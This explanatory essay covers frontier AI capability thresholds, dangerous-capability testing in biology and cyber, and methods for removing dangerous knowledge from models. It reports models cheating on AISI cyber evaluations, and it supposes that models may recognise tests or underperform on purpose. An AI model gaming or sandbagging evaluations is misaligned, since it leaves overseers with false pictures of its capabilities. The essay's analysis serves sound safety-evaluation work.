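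Even a modest chance that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability can justify the safeguards for that level, because a company can usually loosen an unnecessary filter but can't undo an attack.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was Critical. It had concluded this the night before, based on several days of test results and expert opinion.

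OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards. A commentary on the framework's 2025 text, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had noted that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. OpenAI had set the threshold in advance but left much of the response for later, and was still working on it when Astra arrived.

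OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, but continued training and testing the model wherever the controls were in place. It also stopped one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its expanded monitoring took roughly 20 percent of the computing power used by the activity it monitored. Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when it had specified its safeguards, and on whether the promise applied to a model that was only possibly Critical. The framework does not clearly settle either question.

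On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra had met the threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended software and work out how to use them "without a person guiding each step". The framework's phrase is "without human intervention", which is stricter if taken literally, because a person who chooses the targets and supplies the tools has intervened even if the model does the rest alone. OpenAI may only have been putting the definition into plainer words.

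Anthropic handled its doubts about models' biological capabilities differently at its two levels. It places a new model at one of them, CB-1, by default. In the summary at the start of the September assessment, Anthropic states that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities. Later in the assessment, it says it is difficult to be fully confident about whether a model passes this threshold, and that it had "conservatively treated" less capable models as having passed it. Someone who read only the summary would think the evidence was firmer than it was.

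In June, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. In one exercise, teams of general biologists using the model had mostly done better than teams that included specialists in the relevant plant disease. But Anthropic thought the model was poor at producing original ideas and tended to go along with plans even after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic also had no laboratory evidence that the model's designs would work. Despite the lower rating, it blocked the public version from helping with frontier biology research. In September, it rated Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 too, again with some uncertainty, and kept the same restrictions.

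A CB-2 rating would hardly change anything for people using the public model, because Anthropic already restricts it as if it might be CB-2. The rating matters more for security. At CB-2, Anthropic recommends that developers protect a model's parameters well enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to obtain them. It admitted in June that a determined and highly capable state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unrestricted biological abilities of Mythos 5, for example by stealing the parameters. So if Anthropic had rated the model CB-2, it would probably have fallen short of its own recommendation. Its policy would still have allowed this because of a change it made in February.

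### What a threshold commits Anthropic to

Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 and built it on if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of capability, the company would apply a stricter set of safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, mainly covers chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with modest resources and expertise. Under the May 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the existing thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, the company first had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and check that the model did not need stronger ones.

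Anthropic (2026) replaced this system on 24 February, saying that it had found fixed levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results come in.

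The company also doubted that it could meet the highest levels alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged in a report that stopping the most capable states from stealing a model's parameters is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

For each threshold, the new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures are usually more demanding, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. Little changed for CB-1, where the company still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Much more changed at the higher levels, where the company now mostly has to publish an analysis of the risk and explain why it is going ahead.

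Anthropic still promises to delay if it has built, or is about to build, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It would then wait as long as necessary for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise is weaker when a competitor is close behind, which is also when the company would feel the most pressure to hurry. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but any company in a race could make it, even one of the least careful.

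The rewritten policy requires more openness. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds. If it wants to go ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar dangers, its board and an independent trust must both approve the report. In other cases, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide.

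It is hard to say whether the public is safer under the new policy. A company that publishes an honest account of a risk it is taking gives outsiders something to object to, which a vague promise would not. But the old rule could stop a release, and now the people reading the analysis have to decide whether to stop one.

### Who should set the levels?

One objection is that companies write the levels, apply them to their own products, and revise them when they become inconvenient. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, it also narrowed them. Previously, the only insiders its security did not have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the change minor, and it may have been, but the timing makes it look convenient.

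Revising rules often can improve them, as it did the American guidelines on recombinant DNA. Officials announced each proposed change to those guidelines in advance, and a committee voted on it in public. Anthropic's board, by contrast, approves changes to the company's policy after consulting the trust, and the company can publish them on the day they take effect. The policy went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February and July 2026.

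Company insiders also make the final ratings. At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. The leaders usually have a commercial reason to prefer a lower rating, but they don't always choose one. OpenAI put Astra at its highest level and accepted delays. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described holding back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

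Defenders of the present system reply that outsiders don't know enough to assess a model properly. Assessors need early access to the model, a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and people who know how to draw out its full capabilities. Developers have all of these, and Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for outside review of its risk reports.

This is a good reason for developers to do much of the testing. It is a weaker reason for them to choose the levels, because someone can decide how much help with a weapon is too much without knowing how a model works. The defence is weakest when test results are ambiguous. Once Anthropic's own experts say they can't tell from the evidence whether a model has crossed a threshold, their extra knowledge helps little further. Someone must still decide how much doubt the public should have to accept, and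 a company has no special claim to make that decision for everyone else.

The citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, took so long to judge one technique that a similar board could hardly judge every new AI model. But such a board could decide in advance what to do when the experts can't agree. Governments have mostly left even that decision to the companies. The EU code requires each developer to define measurable levels of danger, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, but lets the developer choose where to set them.

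The companies accept part of the criticism. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. OpenAI has called for international standards with shared definitions of good evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The Russian-language article *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to let outside organisations audit its capability tests. OpenAI later proposed that all leading developers share a set of thresholds and prove at each one that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify where the thresholds would lie or how a developer would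 pass them.

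## What can tests of dangerous capabilities show, and what can they not?

A capability threshold is only useful if someone can tell whether a model has reached it. Developers and governments use dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model could materially help cause severe harm. Testers replace the harmful task with a safer one, such as an exam about viruses or an attack on a practice computer network. How much they learn depends largely on how close the safer task is to the real one.

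### From exams to experiments

The easiest test to run is a set of questions with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Experts average 22 percent on it, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent. A poor score is somewhat reassuring, because a model that doesn't know the basics is unlikely to guide anyone through a laboratory procedure. A good score is harder to interpret, because experts write such questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer.

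Small differences between scores mean little. When Anthropic updated the way it runs this test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59 to 55 percent and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56 to 59 percent, which reversed their ranking even though neither model had changed.

Simulated tasks take more work to set up, because someone has to build an environment for the model to act in. A success shows a real ability, but testers need a reliable way to mark the result, which is difficult in biology. For example, Anthropic tests whether a model can design DNA that evades suppliers' checks, and a program marks the designs. Anthropic says the program may reject some designs that would work and accept others that would not produce a working virus. The company plans to drop the test.

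In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model and judge how good it is. They can notice mistakes that a marking program would miss, such as a quantity wrong by a factor of ten. But they don't always agree. Anthropic asked its experts to rate Mythos 5.1 from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Two of the three chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

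Only a controlled trial, which compares people who have the model with similar people who don't, measures uplift directly. Such trials are slow and expensive, so few exist, and in most of them the participants wrote plans instead of doing the work.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a real laboratory, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, to test whether AI would help them make a virus from its known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus that is common in gene therapy.

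The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so that filters would not hide the models' capabilities. Everyone worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 sessions of four hours. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and an inventory that included materials they didn't need. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

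The main question was how many people would complete three tasks: growing human cells, assembling loops of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent).

Nine successes are too few to show that AI was no help. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI having cut a novice's chances by three quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the work was much harder than they expected. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

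The researchers later fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks, which also included accurate pipetting and measuring RNA. They estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By this estimate, there is roughly an 86 percent chance that AI helped at all. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less trust than the main comparison, but other measures also suggest that AI helped. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and its members succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

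These models did very well on written biology tests, but the benefit to participants was small. One possible reason is that the models often gave people the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn how to handle cells by watching someone do it. Many participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of those with AI never showed a model a photograph of their work, although people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues cannot say how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the users.

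The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful result for anyone setting a restriction, because it makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models made a typical novice five or ten times as likely to succeed at this kind of work. But statistics can't settle whether 1.4 times counts as the "significant" help that Anthropic's CB-1 threshold requires, because that depends on how many people would try and how bad a success would be.

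### A network with 32 steps

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack. In a simulated company network called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to one section and has to steal the contents of a protected database. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, from exploring the network to stealing passwords and moving between machines. Testers can therefore record how far a model got even when it didn't finish.

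The table gives results from 2026 for this network and two others. Cooling Tower includes the systems that control industrial equipment. Zero Energy, the hardest, has much stronger security.

| Network | Model | Reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | Never finished; 16 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | Finished 3 of 10 runs; 22 steps on average |
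| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | April and May | Finished 2 of 10 runs in the first report, 3 of 10 in the second |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | Finished 6 of 10 runs |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2, an open-weight model | July | Kept pace with Opus 4.6 to step 11, then stalled |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | Never finished |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | Finished 3 of 10 runs |
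| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | Never finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | Finished all 11 uninterrupted runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | Finished all 12 runs |

The April results for Claude models come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the May results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The lower figure for GPT-5.5 appeared in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

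Ten runs are enough to show that a model can do something but too few to estimate its success rate precisely. If a model finishes three of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. So the increase from three to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview might be partly luck, though the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. The average number of steps completed is a steadier measure because it also counts progress in unfinished runs.

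Unlike the other two, Zero Energy has no route that its designers planted for an attacker to find. The testers gave the models only the goal of taking control of the company's research systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the institute as saying that the models found attack paths it had not intentionally put there. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 hours and cost $168.

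### What a success proves, and what a failure leaves open

If a model completes an attack even once without human help, it can do so with those tools against that target, even if its other runs failed.

Testers still have to check how the model succeeded, because it may have cheated or benefited from a mistake in the set-up. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that found the answer in a file left behind by the testers would have shown only that it can search files. In Zero Energy, a wrongly configured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute as saying that the models therefore started "from a position of assumed compromise". Their success shows what they can do inside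 such a network, but not whether they could have broken into it.

A failure has many more possible explanations, from a poor prompt or a missing tool to bad luck. The first version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test revealed very little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Similarly, when GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones, the institute could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. It explains this in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

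Testers can at least put a number on the luck. Suppose that a model succeeds with probability *p* each time and that the runs are independent. The chance that it fails all of *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, set this equal to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A tester who sees no successes in 30 runs can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true success rate, *p*, is below 0.095, or about 10 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a good approximation of this upper limit. With ten failures in ten runs, the limit is 26 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent would take about 300 failures in a row.

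A success rate of a few percent can still be dangerous, because an attacker can try many times. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of runs has about a one in five chance of failing all 30 tests. If criminals used it against 60 companies with similar networks, they could expect about three break-ins and would have a 95 percent chance of at least one. AISI estimates that a long run on The Last Ones costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, so 60 runs would cost about $5,100.

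The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which they often are not. If all 30 runs use the same faulty tool, they may all fail for that reason, and together they then provide little more evidence than a single run. Even if the runs are independent, the 10 percent limit applies only to the prompt, tools, budget and target that the tester used, so it does not cover someone with a better tool.

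Failure on a test is more informative when the task is easier than causing the real harm and anyone able to cause that harm could also do the task. For example, a model that can't read computer code, even with plenty of help, almost certainly can't write a new exploit. Anthropic treats two of its tests on designing biological sequences this way, calling them "necessary but insufficient" indicators. Poor results would be a reason to doubt that a model could help design a new pathogen. But the latest models do well on both tests, so their results don't provide that reassurance.

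### Getting the best performance out of a model

Elicitation is the attempt to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. This is a particular problem for a restriction, because the people it is meant to stop may work harder at elicitation than the testers did.

Testers can underestimate a model just by limiting how much text it may process. AI companies count text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. In its tests of single hacking skills, AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within that limit, and it solved the sixth every time when AISI removed the limit. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached a limit of 100 million tokens, so its April score was probably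 too low as well.

Models can also do better when they learn from earlier attempts. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, models study measurements of RNA sequences, predict the scores of other sequences, and design new ones. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it reports on eight attempts by an older model, along with more time and tokens. A malicious user could similarly keep notes on earlier attempts and give them to a model.

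Refusals can also hide an ability, so Anthropic ran much of its biology testing on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which it had not trained to be harmless. Even this version sometimes refused, and Anthropic suspects that it had somewhat worse scientific judgement than the released model. Testers who remove the refusals may therefore be measuring a model that differs slightly from the released one. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, or perform below their real ability, which would make a failure even weaker evidence that the ability is missing.

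Two assessments of GPT-6 Astra show how much results depend on the test set-up. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In December, AISI announced that the same model had taken over a hardened network in every run it finished. Both findings can be right, because AISI had switched off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the router mistake gave the model a head start. But anyone who took the September result as a limit on the model would have underestimated the risk.

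### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops being informative when models get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest single-skill tasks every time. AISI measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete reliably. Without the token limit, it could no longer calculate that length, because the collection had no tasks hard enough to show where the models would start to fail. Anthropic has likewise stopped running many of its automated tests of AI research skills, because recent models beat the highest human scores.

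Testers respond by building harder tests, but this takes time. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as saying, "It was solved the first time we used it."

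The test gave almost no warning of the improvement, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra then succeeded every time. Partial scores might have given earlier warning. With results this consistent, the network can't show which of the two Astra models is better at finding a way in, only that the newer one did it faster and more cheaply. The institute plans a version with stronger isolation and separate starting points inside and outside the network.

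Trials with people take even longer. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. By September, Anthropic was assessing Mythos 5.1. The trial remains good evidence about how novices used the models of mid-2025, but it can't show how much a later model would help. The researchers also warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

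A test result can go out of date even when the model's name stays the same. The two versions of Mythos Preview in the table were only weeks apart, and AISI concluded that a large jump in ability does not always require a new release. Anyone relying on a test result therefore needs to know which version the testers had.

### How Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1

When Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1, the tests that are easier to run were no longer reassuring. The difficult question was whether the model had reached CB-2, meaning that it could replace the rare experts a weapons team needs.

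Most of the automated tests suggested that Mythos 5.1 could be dangerous. For the RNA test, the company Dyno Therapeutics had results from 57 people at the top of the American job market in this field. Mythos 5.1 predicted the scores of unfamiliar sequences better than 90 percent of them did, and Anthropic concluded that it matched the best. It also did well at predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell would assemble properly. The sequences for both tests were unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers during training.

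The company then looked at how people worked with the model on longer projects. In one exercise, five teams, each including a biologist with a doctorate, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three did not. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best team without specialists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. In the exercise Anthropic reported in June, general biologists had mostly done better than specialists. With so few teams, the difference between the two exercises could be due to chance.

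Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 because of weaknesses its experts noticed. The model rarely produced new ideas and tended to return to the same design however people prompted it. It gave over-optimistic plans until someone challenged them, and sometimes misrepresented what published papers had found. Some of its figures for doses and yields turned out to be guesses. Users who knew the subject caught such errors, while others carried them into their plans. The model is a poor replacement for an expert because people need an expert to use it safely.

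This argument is reasonable, but it rests on the model's failures, some of which may have come from how Anthropic ran the tests. The company says that better prompts and tools partly corrected the weaknesses, and that the helpful-only version may have exaggerated them. But it also says that the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even after persistent effort, which makes them better evidence than a few bad answers would be.

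An outside commentary, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but criticises the process. It says the decision may have depended on fewer than ten experts, and it estimates that people taking the RNA test had between two and ten times the resources that Anthropic gave the model. Its main concern is that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its biological assessment, although it gave outside testers a version of the model to assess other risks. This concern is justified, because outsiders can rerun an automated test but can't easily check an expert's impression from a published summary.

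### The distance between a test and real harm

Even a test with a clear result measures only part of what an attack would involve. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory, so participants did not have to obtain materials without attracting attention. They also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of it. A novice attempting a real attack would face more obstacles and might fail at one of them with or without AI, but might also have months instead of weeks, a better model, or a friend with some training.

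The simulated networks have no human defenders. In The Last Ones, nothing defends the network, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but no security team to watch for intruders and respond. This omission may matter, because Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent on evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent, even though its other abilities had improved sharply. In another set of simulated networks, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that models left warning signs when defences were active, and that their results varied a lot between runs.

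Real networks can also be easier to break into than the simulation. Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. He warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks without human help. He based this judgement on what the centre knows about ordinary companies' security, which no test of a model could have shown.

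Some of these gaps make tests overstate the danger and others make tests understate it, so officials can't correct for them with a standard discount. They have to consider in each case which obstacles remain between a model passing the test and someone causing harm. For a virus, the obstacle may be the difficulty of getting materials and learning to handle them, while for a cyberattack it may be little more than a security team that is on duty at the right time.

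### Can safety margins make up for imperfect tests?

Defenders of testing can reply that engineers often rely on imperfect tests. Engineers don't know the exact load at which a bridge will collapse, so they keep traffic well below their best estimate and inspect the bridge regularly. An AI developer could likewise apply safeguards before its tests show clear danger, and repeat the tests often enough to notice when a model is approaching that point.

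Anthropic already does some of this, with its cautious CB-1 ratings and its extra limits on biology research. It also tests several versions of a model during training and considers the trend as well as the final score.

The comparison with bridges is weaker for choosing the size of the safety margin. Engineers measure both a bridge's traffic and its strength in units of weight, but nobody knows how many extra points on a virology exam correspond to one more person who could make a weapon. If a developer sets its trigger at 80 percent instead of 90 to leave a safety margin, it has no good way of knowing whether that margin is large or tiny.

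A margin also has to cover progress made before the next test, and forecasts of that progress have been poor. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, and two models then exceeded even the faster trend. A developer who used the first estimate to plan for the next eight months would have allowed for a doubling, but at the revised rate the length would have more than tripled.

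So margins and repeated tests are a good reason to apply safeguards early, when the evidence is still unclear, but a much weaker reason to leave safeguards off because a model has failed a test of a dangerous capability. Leaving them off requires a wide margin on a test that models have not saturated, a serious effort to elicit the capability, and some evidence that the task is a necessary part of the harm. Few current tests of the leading models meet all these conditions.

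Repeated testing also helps only if the developer can still tighten access after a bad result, which it can't do for copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

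## Can a dangerous capability be removed from a model?

People can strip the filters and refusals from a model they have downloaded, so a restriction on an open-weight model is likely to last only if the parameters lack the capability. Removing the capability would also help a developer that keeps its model on its own machines, because a jailbreak can't bring out a capability the model doesn't have.

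Researchers have tried leaving dangerous text out of the training data, training a finished model to forget it, and confining each dangerous subject to a part of the model that an operator can switch off. Harmful and harmless skills have a lot in common, which complicates all three methods.

### Skills that share parts

Designing a vaccine and making a virus spread more easily require much of the same knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) describes how this overlap also occurs inside a model. Harmful and harmless requests use the same technical words, so the model represents them similarly in its early and middle layers, which build general concepts. The two kinds of task separate mainly in the later layers. A network also represents more concepts than it can keep separate, so one unit often serves several unrelated concepts.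 A change that stops a model from writing exploits can therefore also make it worse at checking security patches.

Researchers had long suspected that removing one subject from a model damages its other knowledge because the subjects overlap inside the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes a direct test. The team trained six small language models on English Wikipedia, keeping biology separate from other subjects to a different degree in each, and then used three standard methods to make every model forget biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the most separate biology suffered about a quarter as much damage to their other knowledge under two of the methods, and about three quarters as much under the third. The data and the forgetting methods were the same for every model, so the overlap must have caused part of the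 damage.

An average score can hide such damage. *PreUnlearn* (2026) notes that most earlier studies reported overall scores or a few spot checks, which don't show how the harm spreads from the target to the rest of its field and then to distant subjects. Suppose a general exam covers 57 subjects, and forgetting dangerous virology lowers a model's score in each of four biology subjects from 70 to 30 percent. The average over all 57 would fall by less than three points. A developer might accept that loss without noticing that the model had become much less useful to doctors.

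### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether data filtering can prevent a model from learning biology related to weapons. They used a language model to list the key terms in 24,453 documents on the subject that other researchers had collected. A program then searched the training data and flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. A small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts, could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones.

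The researchers' stronger filter removed everything the program flagged. Their weaker filter used the classifier in the final stage of training, which reduced the share of documents removed at that stage from 9.4 to 5.0 percent. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training did.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters, and tested them on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions are fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. One asks which mutations appeared when H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals, which is close to what the American biosecurity board wanted to keep out of print in 2011. Someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46 percent on the test, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the list of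 options alone.

The filtered models scored about as well as chance when they rated each answer without seeing the other options. Their scores did not drop on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on the dangerous documents. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, disrupts a finished model's activations when it processes dangerous text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about weapons.

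The researchers admit that 10,000 steps is few for a determined attacker. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. But if somebody publishes a similar collection, attackers won't have to pay for it.

Filtering also does little once someone gives the model the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A model with a search tool could look up what its developer left out. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the passage, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The researchers argue that a person who can find the passage can read it without the model. This is reasonable for an expert, but a novice may need the model to explain it.

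The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology by rewriting the dangerous documents with errors and adding the false versions to the training data. This often raised the models' scores on the test. They suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering training data seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text without making their models reliably harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns a precise scientific fact from a few documents, but can become rude or too obliging without any precise knowledge.

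In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) reduced the harm to unrelated skills by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. A biography that mentions a drug can then stay in the training data without the medical details. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered models needed roughly 7,000 times as much computing power as unfiltered ones to reach a given level in medicine. The effect was greater in larger models, which matters because O'Brien and colleagues' models were much weaker than the leading ones.

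### Training a finished model to forget

Filtering has to happen before training, but developers often discover a danger afterwards. Unlearning starts with the finished model. Many recent studies compare their methods with representation misdirection, which the creators of WMDP proposed in 2024. It trains the model to reduce the sum

‖*h*(*x*_danger) − *c*·*u*‖² + *α*‖*h*(*x*_ordinary) − *h*₀(*x*_ordinary)‖²

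Here *h* stands for the activations at a chosen layer, and *h*₀ for the original model's activations at the same layer. The direction *u* is random, *c* sets how far to push, and *α* sets how much weight to give to ordinary text. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text towards a meaningless pattern, so that later layers get little usable information from them. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text close to those of the original model.

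The second part protects only the kinds of text that the developer includes as ordinary. If these are general articles, the model may keep its knowledge of history and grammar but lose its knowledge of vaccines. Ronchetti therefore pairs each type of dangerous request with harmless requests from the same field. The method finds the directions in the model's activations that the harmless requests use most, and allows changes only in the others. In the layers that Ronchetti altered, about 8 percent of the directions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in activations on harmless requests, which left plenty of room for changes.

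The results on four small open models were uneven. One model complied with 22.5 percent of the harmful requests before the change and 3.9 percent after it, and still answered every matched harmless request correctly. Another model's compliance fell only from 30.6 to 23.3 percent. A quicker version of the method reduced one model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 41.1 to 39.1 percent, still well above the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing. The method also protects only harmless skills that resemble the supplied examples.

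Even after a developer successfully removes a fact from a model, it may be recoverable from related facts that the model retains. For example, a model trained to forget which city a woman lives in can still infer the answer if it retains the fact that she walks to work at the Louvre. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes how indirect questions can lead a model to piece a fact back together from related ones. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that current methods still leak in this way and struggle to make a model forget thoroughly without making it less useful. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that removed skills also often return after further training.

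### Modules that an operator can switch off

A company might want to offer virology capabilities to one group of customers and cybersecurity capabilities to another, depending on how it has vetted them. With filtering, it would need to train a separate model for each combination of subjects, which is far too expensive for leading models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method for getting all the combinations from one training run.

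A standard language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer contains a large block of units that transforms the activations. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds a much smaller module beside it for each dangerous subject. The block's output becomes

output = core(*h*) + *m*₁·module₁(*h*) + *m*₂·module₂(*h*) + …

where *h* is the incoming activations and each *m* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

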